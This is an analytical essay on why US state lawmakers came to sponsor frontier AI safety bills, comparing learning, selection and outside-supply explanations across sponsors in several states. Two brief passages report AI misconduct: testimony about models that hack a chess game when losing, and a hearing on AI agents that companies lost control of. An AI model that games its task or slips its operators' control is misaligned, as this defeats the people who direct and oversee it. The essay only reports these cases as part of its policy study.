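Didech, a lawyer, has sat in the Illinois House since 2019. His first known frontier bill is HB 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). The printed bill is dated 18 February 2025, while the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *HB 3506* (2025) gives 7 February. The dates may differ because one counts from filing and the other from a later step. Going by the earlier date, Didech's bill came one day after Edly-Allen's provenance bill. The two lawmakers, who later became partners, were both working on AI that month, Edly-Allen on labelling fake images and Didech on the companies with the most advanced models.

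HB 3506 would have required developers to write, publish and follow a "safety and security protocol", a term also used in California's vetoed SB 1047. Developers would also have had to publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days and hire an outside auditor every year. Didech filed an amendment on 8 April. Three days later the House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee, and Edly-Allen's provenance bill stalled in the Senate the same day.

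He returned in 2026 with HB 4705, a bill to protect children who use chatbots. In these two bills, he started with catastrophic risk and took up a present harm later, the reverse of the order that learning predicts.

That reading depends on what he did before 2025 and on where the bill's text came from. In six years in the House, he had ample time to lead a bill on privacy or automated decisions, and if he did, HB 3506 would look more like a second step. HB 3506 shares its central term with California's well-known SB 1047, and its text could have come from an advocacy group or from a legislator who had simply read that bill.

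Didech's public remarks defend his bills without explaining how he came to them. When a representative of a startup coalition objected that separate state standards could hurt small firms, he compared his 2026 bill to the rule that every carmaker must fit seatbelts, Vandalia Radio reported. On the House floor, he described SB 315 as protection against "the most catastrophic risks", according to Capitol News Illinois. A sponsor could pick up either argument quickly or reach it after years of reading, so these remarks don't show whether selection or outside supply better explains his sponsorship.

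### Alex Bores

Bores knew more about AI before taking office than the other four. He described his background in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a 2025 podcast interview with Nathan Labenz. He worked in technology for nearly a decade, almost five years of it at Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software to governments and businesses. He joined as a data scientist and rose to lead a large part of its government business. While working in the industry, he also earned a master's degree in computer science, specialising in machine learning. He ran for the Assembly when a Manhattan seat opened in 2022 because, he said, he had spent his career using technology to patch up bad policy and wanted to design the policy himself.

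His legislative work outside AI also involved technology. He pushed for state agencies to adopt cloud computing, and he helped pass a law that stops employers from claiming inventions workers make in their own time with no connection to the company. He copied the wording of that law exactly from California's. He recalled that technology companies supported the bill, even though it restricted them, because it gave them no new set of rules to follow.

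This is a clear case of political learning, meaning learning about tactics. Bores learned from a bill about employment contracts that the industry accepts a restriction more readily when another state has already written it. That experience may have made it easier for him to accept California's wording in the RAISE Act later, but it can't explain why he chose to legislate on catastrophic risk.

The order of Bores's AI bills doesn't explain his sponsorship of the RAISE Act either. In the interview, he described two bills on present harms and said both were in the same session as the RAISE Act. One encouraged the use of C2PA, an open industry standard for metadata that records where an image or sound came from, so that people can tell real material from deepfakes. The other protected companies from legal liability when they red-team their own systems, which means deliberately attacking them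 to find faults. A company risks breaking the law when it tests whether its model can produce sexual images of children, and Bores wanted to encourage such tests.

In this account, he worked on all of these issues at once rather than starting with deepfakes and later moving to frontier AI. The two categories also fit someone with his background poorly. The red-teaming bill dealt with a present harm by making it safer for developers to test their models, and testing is central to frontier bills too.

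One episode might count as learning from a present-harm bill. Bores said the C2PA bill had met surprising resistance, even though the industry had developed the standard itself and anyone could use it for free. That experience could make a lawmaker trust companies' voluntary promises less. Elsewhere in the interview, he described the RAISE Act as a way to stop AI companies from behaving like the tobacco and oil companies that knew about the harm they caused and denied it. But he did not connect this aim with the C2PA episode, and he was already sponsoring the RAISE Act when he told the story.

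He did learn from another lawmaker's frontier bill. He said critics of earlier regulation had objected that it would catch startups and other small companies, which fits SB 1047, though he doesn't name the bill. He therefore limited the RAISE Act to companies that had spent $100 million on training models, which he thought was still fewer than ten firms, and exempted academic research. He also kept the duties close to promises that the leading developers had made during the Biden administration.

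### Why Bores chose frontier risk

Bores sorts concerns about AI, and the bills that address them, by whether the concern is pessimistic or optimistic, short-term or long-term, and about a particular use or the model in general. By "short-term" he means harms that are definitely here already, such as discrimination and privacy violations, and by "long-term" he means harms that have not arrived or are only beginning.

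Three questions with two answers each sort bills into eight categories. Bores said most of his colleagues were working on short-term, pessimistic bills. He had bills in many of the categories himself, but he put the RAISE Act among the long-term bills because "that is a place that not as many people are focused". He said this did not make it the only important subject.

This is an account of selection, since Bores arrived with the knowledge, but he also looked at what other lawmakers were doing and chose a subject they were neglecting. Present-harm bills therefore did influence his choice, though they were other people's bills. If enough lawmakers work on deepfakes and hiring software, a colleague who wants to make a difference has a reason to work on something else. None of the four explanations quite covers this, because they all place the cause in a lawmaker's own record or in an approach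 from outside.

Voters don't seem to have pushed him. He thought AI would not rank near the top in a poll of his district, one of the wealthiest and best educated in the state, where people worried about the cost of living, public safety and schools. But his expertise created demand for his work on AI, or at least revealed it. When he mentioned his background, constituents often told him they were frightened of AI and glad somebody was thinking about it.

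Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, can claim some credit for these laws, and Qureshi (2026) lists both the RAISE Act and SB 53 among its victories. But a former data scientist who can discuss training costs and red-teaming for an hour and a half did not need the group's help to understand frontier models.

### Andrew Gounardes

Gounardes, a lawyer who represents part of Brooklyn, worked on children's online safety before frontier AI. In 2023 he introduced two bills that became law in June 2024. The SAFE for Kids Act restricts the "addictive feeds" that social media companies show to under-18s, unless a parent consents. The New York Child Data Protection Act limits the collection and sale of minors' personal data. In 2025 he became the Senate sponsor of the RAISE Act.

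Whether this supports the learning explanation depends partly on what counts as AI. The 2024 law covers feeds produced by recommendation algorithms, many of which use machine learning, and it treats the product's design as the problem. A senator who has already argued with large companies about how their algorithms affect people has done some of the preparation for a frontier bill. But the law is meant to protect children from compulsive use, and its remedy is parental consent. Neither offers much guidance on how a developer should keep a model from helping someone make a nerve agent.

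Gounardes fits the learning explanation better than Bores does but less well than Edly-Allen does. His record would look the same if Bores had needed a Senate partner and approached the colleague who had just beaten the technology companies on children's feeds. Without a detailed account from Gounardes of how he joined, the order of his bills is nearly the only evidence.

### Scott Wiener

Wiener is the counterexample, because he took up catastrophic AI risk without first introducing a deepfake or hiring bill of his own. His best-known earlier technology bill was California's 2018 net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. In September 2023 he introduced SB 294, an outline of a safety law for the most advanced AI models, which appears to have been his first AI bill of any kind. He introduced the full proposal, SB 1047, in February 2024.

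Wiener's example shows that lawmakers don't need experience with present-harm bills to sponsor a frontier bill, though such experience might help those who lack his advantages. He represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, so his constituents include researchers who worry about catastrophic risk, and he could hear their arguments outside formal hearings. This is consistent with the selection explanation, which allows for lawmakers whose interest in the issue comes from their districts.

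Scott Wiener's net neutrality bill had taught him how to pass a contested technology law over the opposition of large companies while federal policy was moving in the opposite direction. By February 2026 he was recommending SB 53 as a national standard despite President Trump's order against state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A broader version of the learning explanation, in which any hard technology bill is good preparation, would fit him well, but it would also fit so many experienced lawmakers that it would predict very little.

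There is stronger evidence that sponsors learned from earlier frontier AI bills than from deepfake bills. The clearest example of learning in Wiener's career came after he had started on frontier AI, when he narrowed his bill following the veto of SB 1047. Bores drew on the same failure when he set his threshold.

### How far to trust the sponsors' accounts

All five have had reasons to present their interest in frontier AI in a flattering way. Bores gave his interview while the RAISE Act was pending, and the podcast's page linked to a form for supporting it. It helps such a bill if its sponsor is an expert who saw a neglected danger. Edly-Allen and Didech were arguing for bills when they made their comparisons with social media and seatbelts, respectively. Wiener discussed SB 53 with two legal scholars on *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) three weeks after the signing,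 when he had a success to explain.

Bores's account is the best supported, because much of it can be checked against facts that don't depend on his memory. He earned his degree and worked at Palantir before any of his bills. His claim that few colleagues worked on long-term risk fits the small number of frontier bills in 2025. His motive is harder to check. A politician might take up a neglected issue because it is important, because it brings attention, or for both reasons, but would probably tell an interviewer it was because the issue is important.

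In 2026, after all three laws had passed, Wiener, Bores and Didech called on AI companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. Gounardes and Edly-Allen also signed the letter, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The proposal goes well beyond anything in their laws, and none of them needed it to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, which suggests that they take the subject seriously. Edly-Allen's signature also makes it harder to argue that she merely put her name to a bill that others had prepared. But she signed after the law passed, so it remains unclear what she believed in February 2026, when she filed the two bills.

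### Which explanation fits each sponsor

The table lists the earliest bills for which there is good evidence. An older bill could turn up for any of the five sponsors, and for Didech it could change the verdict.

| Sponsor | First technology bill | First AI bill | First frontier bill | Prior expertise | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edly-Allen | SB 1392 on deepfakes, 2023 | The same | SB 3261 and SB 3312, February 2026 | Education; none in technology | Learning up to 2025, then probably supply through a colleague |
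| Didech | Unclear | HB 3506, February 2025, or earlier | HB 3506, February 2025 | Law | Outside supply or selection |
| Bores | Cloud computing and workers' inventions | Provenance and red-teaming, same session as the RAISE Act | RAISE Act, 2025 | Computer science master's; Palantir | Selection |
| Gounardes | Children's feeds and data, 2023 | Unclear; the feeds bill, if algorithms count | RAISE Act, 2025 | Law; children's online safety | Weakly learning, or recruitment by a colleague |
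| Wiener | Net neutrality, 2018 | SB 294, 2023 | SB 294, 2023, then SB 1047 | Law; San Francisco district | Selection |

In both New York and Illinois, the senator had a record of protecting children or victims of abuse, and the partner in the lower house had the stronger claim to the frontier bill. Wiener's office credits the New York law to Bores and the Illinois law to Didech, and mentions the two senators only as signatories of the letter. The credit may be unfair, since Edly-Allen's caucus calls SB 315 her law and a senator had to get it through the Senate. In Illinois, though, the dates support it, because Didech's frontier bill came a year before hers.

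If that reading is right, work on present harms may matter through both what a lawmaker learns from it and the bills that others then bring her. A member with a frontier bill needs a sponsor in the other chamber, and the obvious choice is a senator who has already passed a technology law, knows the industry's lobbyists and can explain harm in terms that colleagues understand. Years of work on deepfakes or children's data would then make a lawmaker the person a colleague turns to, but would not lead her to catastrophic risk unaided. Two pairs are far too few to establish this, and the same pattern could arise if senators tend to have longer records.

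## Other frontier sponsors, and AI lawmakers who kept to present harms

The five lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws are unusual because they all succeeded. Sponsors in Utah, Michigan, Massachusetts, Nebraska and Tennessee introduced frontier bills that had not become law by July 2026, and some of the country's best-known sponsors of AI discrimination and privacy bills seem never to have sponsored a frontier bill. Adding these people to the comparison does little to support anchoring, and it weakens the case for learning because much of the text and expertise behind the bills that had not passed came from outside the sponsors' offices.

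### Choosing the cases

IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, includes all five failed or stalled bills in its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). On 3 March 2026, the tracker listed active bills with rules specifically for foundation, frontier or general-purpose models in eight states besides California, New York and Illinois. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan name five of the eight, along with Illinois, as following California on catastrophic risk. The other three are less clear cases. Connecticut, where Senator James Maroney has led AI legislation for several years, and Vermont each had a bill that combined rules for large models with rules for other kinds of AI. Virginia's bill may not concern catastrophe at all, since the tracker's category is broad.

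Josh Becker, a California senator, is included because he went from sponsoring bills on present harms to sponsoring frontier bills. He was already known for laws on data brokers and on labelling AI-generated content when he introduced frontier bills in December 2026. Because he was chosen for fitting the pattern, his case shows that lawmakers can make this move, but not how often they do.

This section includes Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California, Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and Michelle Maldonado of Virginia because their discrimination and privacy bills became well known. Bills usually become well known when people fight over them, and a long fight leaves their sponsors less time for a new subject.

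### Fiefia and Finegold

Doug Fiefia worked in the technology industry before he entered the Utah House. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that he worked at Google, still runs partnerships at the software firm Domo, and co-chairs a national task force on state AI policy. In 2025, his first year in office, he sponsored the Utah Digital Choice Act, which lets people move their data from one social media service to another. The following January he introduced HB 286, his frontier bill, and he sponsored a bill on companion chatbots in the same session.

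Like Bores in New York, Fiefia came from the industry and worked on present-harm and frontier bills at the same time, which fits selection. But TechBuzz News reports that the Secure AI Project, the advocacy group that later testified in Illinois, helped shape HB 286, so outside supply also played a part. Fiefia could probably judge the text for himself.

Fiefia used a present harm to argue for the frontier bill on the House floor. Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that he told the story of a teenager called Adam who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. He blamed a company that he said had released its product early to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. Frontier laws largely require companies to publish such protocols and follow them, so a death like this could lead a lawmaker directly to sponsor one. It is uncertain whether Adam's death led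 Fiefia to do so, because he told the story when the bill was already before the House.

Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* that a House committee had backed HB 286 unanimously. After the White House objected, the majority leader had the bill set aside, and the session ended on 6 March without a final vote. The chatbot bill passed the House 68–1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. Fiefia said he would keep refining HB 286 between sessions so that Utah could support innovation and still protect consumers.

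The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) lists Michael McKell as the bill's Senate sponsor. McKell had sponsored Utah's 2023 law restricting minors' social media accounts. He resembles Gounardes and Edly-Allen, the senators in the New York and Illinois pairs. This third pair slightly strengthens the evidence for the pattern, but child safety online is such a popular cause in Utah that many of McKell's colleagues might have fitted it too.

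Barry Finegold of Massachusetts comes closer to what the learning explanation predicts. In January 2023 he filed a bill on generative AI that he had drafted with ChatGPT's help. It dealt with present harms such as discrimination, plagiarism and misuse of personal data, but it placed the duties on the companies running large models, and earlier work on that kind of bill should help most with a frontier bill. Two years later he filed S 37, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, which would have set guardrails for frontier models.

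A simpler reading is that Finegold was already keen on technology, since he asked a chatbot to help write a law so soon after its release. S 37 was also partly an economic development bill, with a trust fund to support the state's AI Hub. And Finegold was still working on present harms, since LegiPlex, a bill tracker, gives the same February 2025 date for S 37 and for his bill on student data privacy.

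The bill's later history offers little evidence about Finegold. On 16 October 2025, seventeen days after Newsom signed SB 53, the Massachusetts Legislature's technology committee replaced S 37 with its own version, S 2630. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that it reproduces the California text. The committee advanced it with four other AI bills, according to Senator Mike Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025). Another of the five would have limited how employers use data they collect by electronically monitoring workers. The legislature then sent S 2630 to the Senate's budget committee, Ways and Means.

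### Michigan, Nebraska and Tennessee

Sarah Lightner, who sponsored Michigan's HB 4668, often works on criminal law. LegiPlex lists a 2025 bill of hers on GPS monitoring for people released without bail. On 24 June 2025 she introduced two AI bills. HB 4667 would create new felonies for using AI to commit a crime, much as Michigan already adds a penalty for carrying a gun during a felony. HB 4668 would require large developers to write and follow safety protocols and hire outside auditors. *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and 'critical harm' measures in Lansing* (2025) notes that HB 4668 shares many features with the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had passed that month.

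At the committee hearing, Lightner briefly outlined the crime bill, as Nichols reported for Michigan Advance. Her example was a grandmother who loses thousands of dollars to a scammer using a fake recording of her granddaughter's voice. Two outside experts argued for the frontier bill. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project warned about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment described models that hack a chess game when they are losing. MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI* reports that Doris answered when a member asked who would police the companies.

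Lightner's remarks in Nichols and MIRS all concern crime, though she may have understood HB 4668 well, since sponsors often leave technical evidence to witnesses. The best explanation for this record is that someone outside the legislature supplied the bill. If work on AI scams had led her to frontier AI, she probably would not have introduced both bills on the same day. The Judiciary Committee approved HB 4668 without changes in September 2025, but LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) still showed it in committee in March 2026.

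In 2025 Tanya Storer, the sponsor of Nebraska's LB 1083, sponsored the state's law requiring parental consent before minors can open social media accounts. In the Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent LB1083* (2026), she bases her case for LB 1083 on recent events and on statements from AI companies and independent experts about risks to children and public safety, not on the earlier law. Doris testified for this bill too, as did Mothers Against Media Addiction, the attorney general's office and the Nebraska Catholic Conference, and nobody testified against it.

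The committee nevertheless replaced all of Storer's text with that of Senator Dave Murman's LB 939 and voted 7–0 to advance the bill, according to Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026). Murman's bill would make chatbot platforms put users' wellbeing and privacy ahead of profit, and would keep minors away from chatbots' humanlike features. The committee had also heard another chatbot bill that day, which Google supported, and advanced it 8–0.

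If this was anchoring, it affected the committee, not the sponsor. Its members had a bill covering both child safety and catastrophe and advanced only child safety. They may also have been cautious because the White House was objecting to Utah's similar bill that winter. LB 1083 died on 17 April 2026, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

After the chatbot version replaced her original bill, Storer proposed a study of AI's risks to public safety, to be carried out between sessions. Her proposal, Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Resolution 421* (2026), also described what the original bill would have required. Eight senators joined her, including two who had voted for the replacement text. Someone else may have supplied the original bill, but Storer seems to have cared about it by the end of the session, since she would have had little reason to propose the study if she had only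 lent her name to the bill.

Deputy Speaker Jason Zachary and Senator Ken Yager sponsored Tennessee's bill and presented it as protection for children and families, according to Upper Cumberland Business Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths*. HB 1898 passed the House on 16 April 2026, but BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists its Senate companion as dead eight days later. Yager also co-sponsored a bill that would have made it a felony to knowingly train AI in ways that might encourage suicide, among other harms. That bill became law, apparently after legislators had turned it into a request for a study (State of Tennessee, 2026).

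Yager was therefore working on a present harm and a frontier bill in the same session, so he is unlikely to have learned about one through the other. The wording of the bills is more informative. Utah's and Nebraska's both required a plan for "public safety and child protection", and Tennessee's had the same words in its title. All three were before their legislatures by 9 February 2026. Sponsors in three states are unlikely to have chosen the same phrase in the same few weeks without help.

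### Becker's move to self-improving AI

Becker's bills span a wider range of subjects than those of the other sponsors here, from consumer privacy to a proposed moratorium. He represents part of Silicon Valley and, before entering the Senate, ran Lex Machina, a company that used software to analyse lawsuits. His DELETE Act lets Californians ask more than 500 data brokers at once to delete their personal data, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. His next major technology law, SB 942 of 2024, requires large providers of generative AI to mark the images, video and audio their systems produce. Early in 2026 he introduced SB 1142, which would require large platforms to take down unauthorised deepfakes and increase the penalties for creating them.

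His December bills would temporarily ban self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, set safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). They go well beyond SB 53, which doesn't limit what companies may build.

Becker's record only partly fits the learning explanation. He began with companies that trade in data, went on to companies that build AI, and ended with the most advanced models, but his bills did not move steadily towards frontier risk. After he had already regulated developers, he went back with SB 1142 to the people who make deepfakes and the platforms that host them. He then jumped to frontier models within a single year.

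Much of the content of Becker's December bills was already under discussion. In September, Representative Ro Khanna was planning a federal ban on self-improving AI until safeguards existed (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations that included baseline safety standards, a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) adds that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to move quickly on legislation. Becker introduced his bills less than three weeks after Newsom's recommendations.

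Becker's earlier work may explain why he was ready to act so fast, but so might his career in technology. He told the San Mateo Daily Journal earlier in 2026 that many people thought policymakers had been "too hands off" with the internet and that this was spurring interest in getting AI right. Edly-Allen drew much the same lesson from social media in Illinois, and an Encode executive repeated it when endorsing Fiefia's bill. Because others share this view, Becker's remark is weak evidence of what he learned from his own legislation.

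Senator Josh Becker's office announced the new legislation in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. Anchoring would predict this consumer language, but it fits the contents of the bills poorly, because a moratorium on self-improving AI isn't a consumer remedy in any ordinary sense. Becker is known for consumer protection and may just have used the description his constituents would recognise.

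### Why some prominent authors have not moved

Until October 2026, Bauer-Kahan looked like a good example of anchoring. Her best-known AI bill, AB 1018, deals with automated decisions and drew its principles from the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights. It stalled again in September 2025, according to LAist, and the next month Newsom vetoed her bill restricting children's use of companion chatbots. In January 2026, Axios' *Inside California's upcoming year in AI* (2026) reported that she planned to work on how AI affects jobs that year and had introduced a bill on data centres' energy use.

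On 27 October she chaired a hearing on how SB 53 was working, where legislators questioned company executives and experts about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that she promised a package of bills for the next session. She said it was unacceptable to release such models "into the wild" and then accept the consequences.

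She has promised a package, not introduced a bill, and she may leave the frontier parts to others. Even so, her early bills did not keep her focused on discrimination permanently. The Assembly's privacy committee, which she chairs, handled SB 53 in 2025, so she encountered frontier AI through her job, and the incidents then gave her a reason to act. She seems to have learned something, but probably more from a colleague's frontier law and its aftermath than from AB 1018.

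Rodriguez sponsored Colorado's 2021 privacy law and its 2024 AI Act. In March 2026 the IAPP tracker listed no frontier bill in Colorado that he could have co-sponsored or voted on. The AI Act was also still in dispute, and legislators delayed it in 2025 and cut it back in 2026. Under Colorado's five-bill limit, a legislator who has to keep repairing an existing law may have no bill left for a new subject, regardless of his views on it.

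Capriglione sponsored Texas's 2023 privacy law and, in 2025, HB 149, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. Texas holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so he couldn't file a frontier bill when proposals spread to other states early in 2026. He had also announced that he would not run again. These practical obstacles aren't evidence of how he sees AI. They don't explain why he chose a general AI law over a frontier bill in 2025, but hardly anyone was sponsoring frontier bills then.

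Maldonado is the hardest to classify. In 2025, Virginia's legislature passed her bill on discrimination by high-risk AI systems, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. In March 2026, Virginia had a bill on foundation, frontier or general-purpose models, HB 713, with a companion in the Senate. The tracker does not list sponsors, so it is unclear whether Maldonado led the bill, supported it or had no involvement.

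Votes would be weak evidence that any of these four has a particular interest in catastrophic risk. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, and its members can hardly all have such an interest. Sponsorship is stronger evidence because it takes time and puts the lawmaker's reputation at stake, which joining a unanimous vote hardly does.

Unfinished work and legislative calendars do more than distance from the companies to explain why some AI lawmakers kept to present harms. A lawmaker in Denver might reasonably leave frontier AI to California, where most of the developers are, but Utah, Nebraska and Michigan all had frontier bills, and no leading developer has its headquarters in those states.

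### Counting the cases

| Lawmaker | Earlier technology bills | Frontier bill | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiefia, Utah | Social media data, 2025 | HB 286; no final House vote | Selection, with outside help on the text |
| Finegold, Massachusetts | Generative AI, 2023 | S 37; committee redrafted it | Learning or selection |
| Lightner, Michigan | Unclear; other bills on criminal procedure | HB 4668; in committee in March 2026 | Outside supply |
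| Storer, Nebraska | Minors' social media, 2025 | LB 1083; committee replaced the text, then it died | Outside supply |
| Zachary and Yager, Tennessee | Unclear | HB 1898; passed the House, died in the Senate | Outside supply |
| Becker, California | Data brokers, AI labelling, deepfakes | Package introduced December 2026 | Learning or selection, with ideas already in circulation |
| Bauer-Kahan, California | Automated decisions, chatbots | Promised a package in October 2026 | Learning, mostly from a frontier law |
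| Rodriguez, Colorado | Privacy, high-risk AI | None on the tracker in March 2026 | Anchoring, or an unfinished law |
| Capriglione, Texas | Privacy, general AI law | None on the tracker in March 2026 | Anchoring, or no session and leaving office |
| Maldonado, Virginia | High-risk AI | Unclear | Unclassified |

Outside supply best explains three of the six frontier proposals, and selection best explains one. Learning and selection explain Becker's and Finegold's proposals about equally well. Among the four lawmakers who wrote discrimination and privacy bills, Rodriguez's and Capriglione's records are consistent with anchoring, but ordinary practical reasons explain them just as well. Bauer-Kahan's record counts against anchoring. No lawmaker's record in the table can be explained only by anchoring or only by learning from present-harm bills.

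Rodriguez, Bauer-Kahan, Capriglione and Maldonado are in the table because of their work on present harms, so they were bound to have done more of it than the frontier sponsors. Comparing the two groups on that measure would be a mistake.

Among the five sponsors who passed a frontier law, only Edly-Allen clearly had an AI bill before her first frontier bill. Among the six lawmakers behind the five bills that failed or stalled, only Finegold clearly did, though Fiefia and Storer had worked on social media. Earlier AI bills therefore don't distinguish the two groups, but party does somewhat better. All five successful sponsors are Democrats, while Fiefia, Lightner, Zachary and Yager are Republicans, and the Republican president was trying to stop such laws. Finegold's bill stalled although he is a Democrat.

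With so few people, chance could produce almost any of these counts. Suppose one in five lawmakers who write prominent present-harm bills eventually sponsors a frontier bill. Four of these lawmakers picked at random would include no frontier sponsor about 41 percent of the time. To reliably distinguish a rate of 20 percent from 10 percent, a study would need roughly 200 lawmakers with present-harm bills and 200 similar lawmakers without them.

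Becker spent years on privacy and labelling before proposing a moratorium on self-improving AI, so lawmakers who start with consumer bills do not always stay focused on consumer harm.

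## Working groups and contacts between lawmakers

A lawmaker's list of bills doesn't show what they heard from colleagues in other states. Since 2023, two networks have connected AI lawmakers. The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group grew to more than 200 members and, as far as outsiders can tell, focused on present harms. The other is a group chat of nine people working on frontier AI. If lawmakers come to frontier bills through people they meet while working on deepfakes or discrimination, some members of the working group should later sponsor frontier bills. A few do, but the dates seldom support this explanation.

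### A working group that grew out of privacy law

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, was one of the architects of Connecticut's 2022 data privacy law. While working on it, he began talking to Robert Rodriguez, who was writing Colorado's. Those conversations gave him the idea for a wider group, according to IAPP's (2023) report from a conference where he spoke. He wanted lawmakers to share their knowledge of the subject and their strategies for passing bills.

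Maroney told a reporter about his plan in May 2023. More than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September, and by October 2024 the group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that also counts state AI bills, convened the group and helped find speakers. A bipartisan steering committee chaired by Maroney chose the topics. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* describes meetings that alternated between open sessions with outside experts and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. Participants agreed not to disclose who said what. The group did not endorse model bills, but members could circulate their own.

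Maroney said many members had no background in technology. They relied on the few who did, including one who had worked at Microsoft, and on bills from states that had already tackled a problem. So the group probably taught its members a good deal about AI. Whether that could have led them to frontier bills depends on which AI topics the group covered.

### What the members studied

Late in 2023, Maroney named government use of AI, algorithmic discrimination and deepfake election advertisements among lawmakers' top priorities for 2024. In October 2024 he told Pluribus News that he was particularly concerned about large language models perpetuating discrimination. He cited a Lehigh University study that found a higher refusal rate for Black mortgage applicants than for white applicants with identical finances. Frontier bills regulate the same kind of model, but to prevent a different harm.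 That month, Future of Privacy Forum (2024) listed data privacy, workforce development and non-consensual intimate images among the topics in the group's scope and did not mention catastrophic risk.

In December 2024, 62 lawmakers from 32 states signed the group's open letter, which IAPP published. They called for strong consumer privacy laws, a right to know when AI makes an important decision about someone's life, and human oversight of systems that make such decisions or manage critical infrastructure. The phrase "loss of control" appears once, in a list of the public's worries. The signatories didn't mention SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed less than three months earlier. Their list of laws covered only enacted ones, but they could have included catastrophic risk among their shared beliefs.

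The clearest record of the group's work is the agenda for two public sessions on 27 January 2025, in Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (2025). Members heard comments on Maroney and Rodriguez's draft framework for "high-risk" AI, the kind used in decisions about people's lives, and on Giovanni Capriglione's draft of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. Fifteen outside speakers had five minutes each, followed by up to ten minutes of questions. They came from organisations such as the AFL-CIO, Google, Microsoft, Workday and Consumer Reports. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or an advocacy group devoted to catastrophic risk.

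Some members also sat on a similar task force at the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). NCSL's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Privacy* lists the group's agenda for a Friday in September, which included a trade association's advice on managing bias and a session on AI in health care.

Nobody outside the working group knows what members discussed in the closed sessions. SB 1047 probably came up in 2024, since the group included Californians, but frontier risk was at most a side topic in the work the group made public.

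Rodriguez, Capriglione, Michelle Maldonado and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan all became known for bills on discrimination or privacy. The first three sat on the steering committee, and Bauer-Kahan signed the letter. Maroney's failed 2024 bill was also the model for Colorado's AI Act, which Rodriguez sponsored. Because of these connections, the four lawmakers' records are not independent tests of anchoring. Lawmakers who share a draft have a reason to keep improving it, and they may stay with one view of AI because their colleagues hold it, whatever their own first bill was about.

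### Why the Future of Privacy Forum withdrew

By early 2025, free-market groups were criticizing the high-risk bills because they thought the required bias assessments would slow innovation. Consumer groups objected to an exemption for decisions that a person had reviewed, because that person might approve whatever the software recommended. On 24 January, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, publicly challenged Jules Polonetsky, the Forum's chief executive, about the Forum's part in promoting the bills, according to the institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*.

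Polonetsky announced the withdrawal on 25 February. He wrote that critics had made inaccurate claims and that the Forum had played no part in the Texas bill. He feared that misperceptions about the working group could spread to the Forum, whose usefulness depended on both parties seeing it as neutral.

In a letter for the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Ted Cruz asked whether the decision to withdraw was connected with President Trump's order ending federal grants related to equity, and demanded documents. Polonetsky had already said that no government grants paid for the working group. Cruz wrote six weeks after the withdrawal, so his letter can't have caused it, but it gives an idea of the political pressure on anyone helping states regulate AI.

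The quarrel was about discrimination bills, but because of it lawmakers lost an established place to hear about frontier AI bills just as these began to spread. Daniel Didech had filed his first frontier AI bill in Illinois that same month.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy has since set up the State AI Policy Forum, which first met on 26 September 2025, three days before Newsom signed SB 53. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar 2025) describes invitation-only sessions under the same confidentiality rule, a steering committee of legislators to guide the choice of topics, and a planned council of academic advisers. The forum's stated aim is to build knowledge without promoting particular policies. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* presents it as a fresh start for legislators. Kshirsagar's announcement names no topics, so it doesn't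 show whether members have studied catastrophic risk.

### Maroney's path from privacy to SB 5

Maroney had worked on AI bills for several years before one of them dealt with frontier developers. His first, SB 1103 of 2023, began with ambitious rules, but most of the duties in the final law applied to state agencies. His broad 2024 bill, SB 2, failed. The Senate passed his 2025 version, also numbered SB 2, but it did not become law after Governor Ned Lamont, who thought it could hamper innovation, threatened a veto, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

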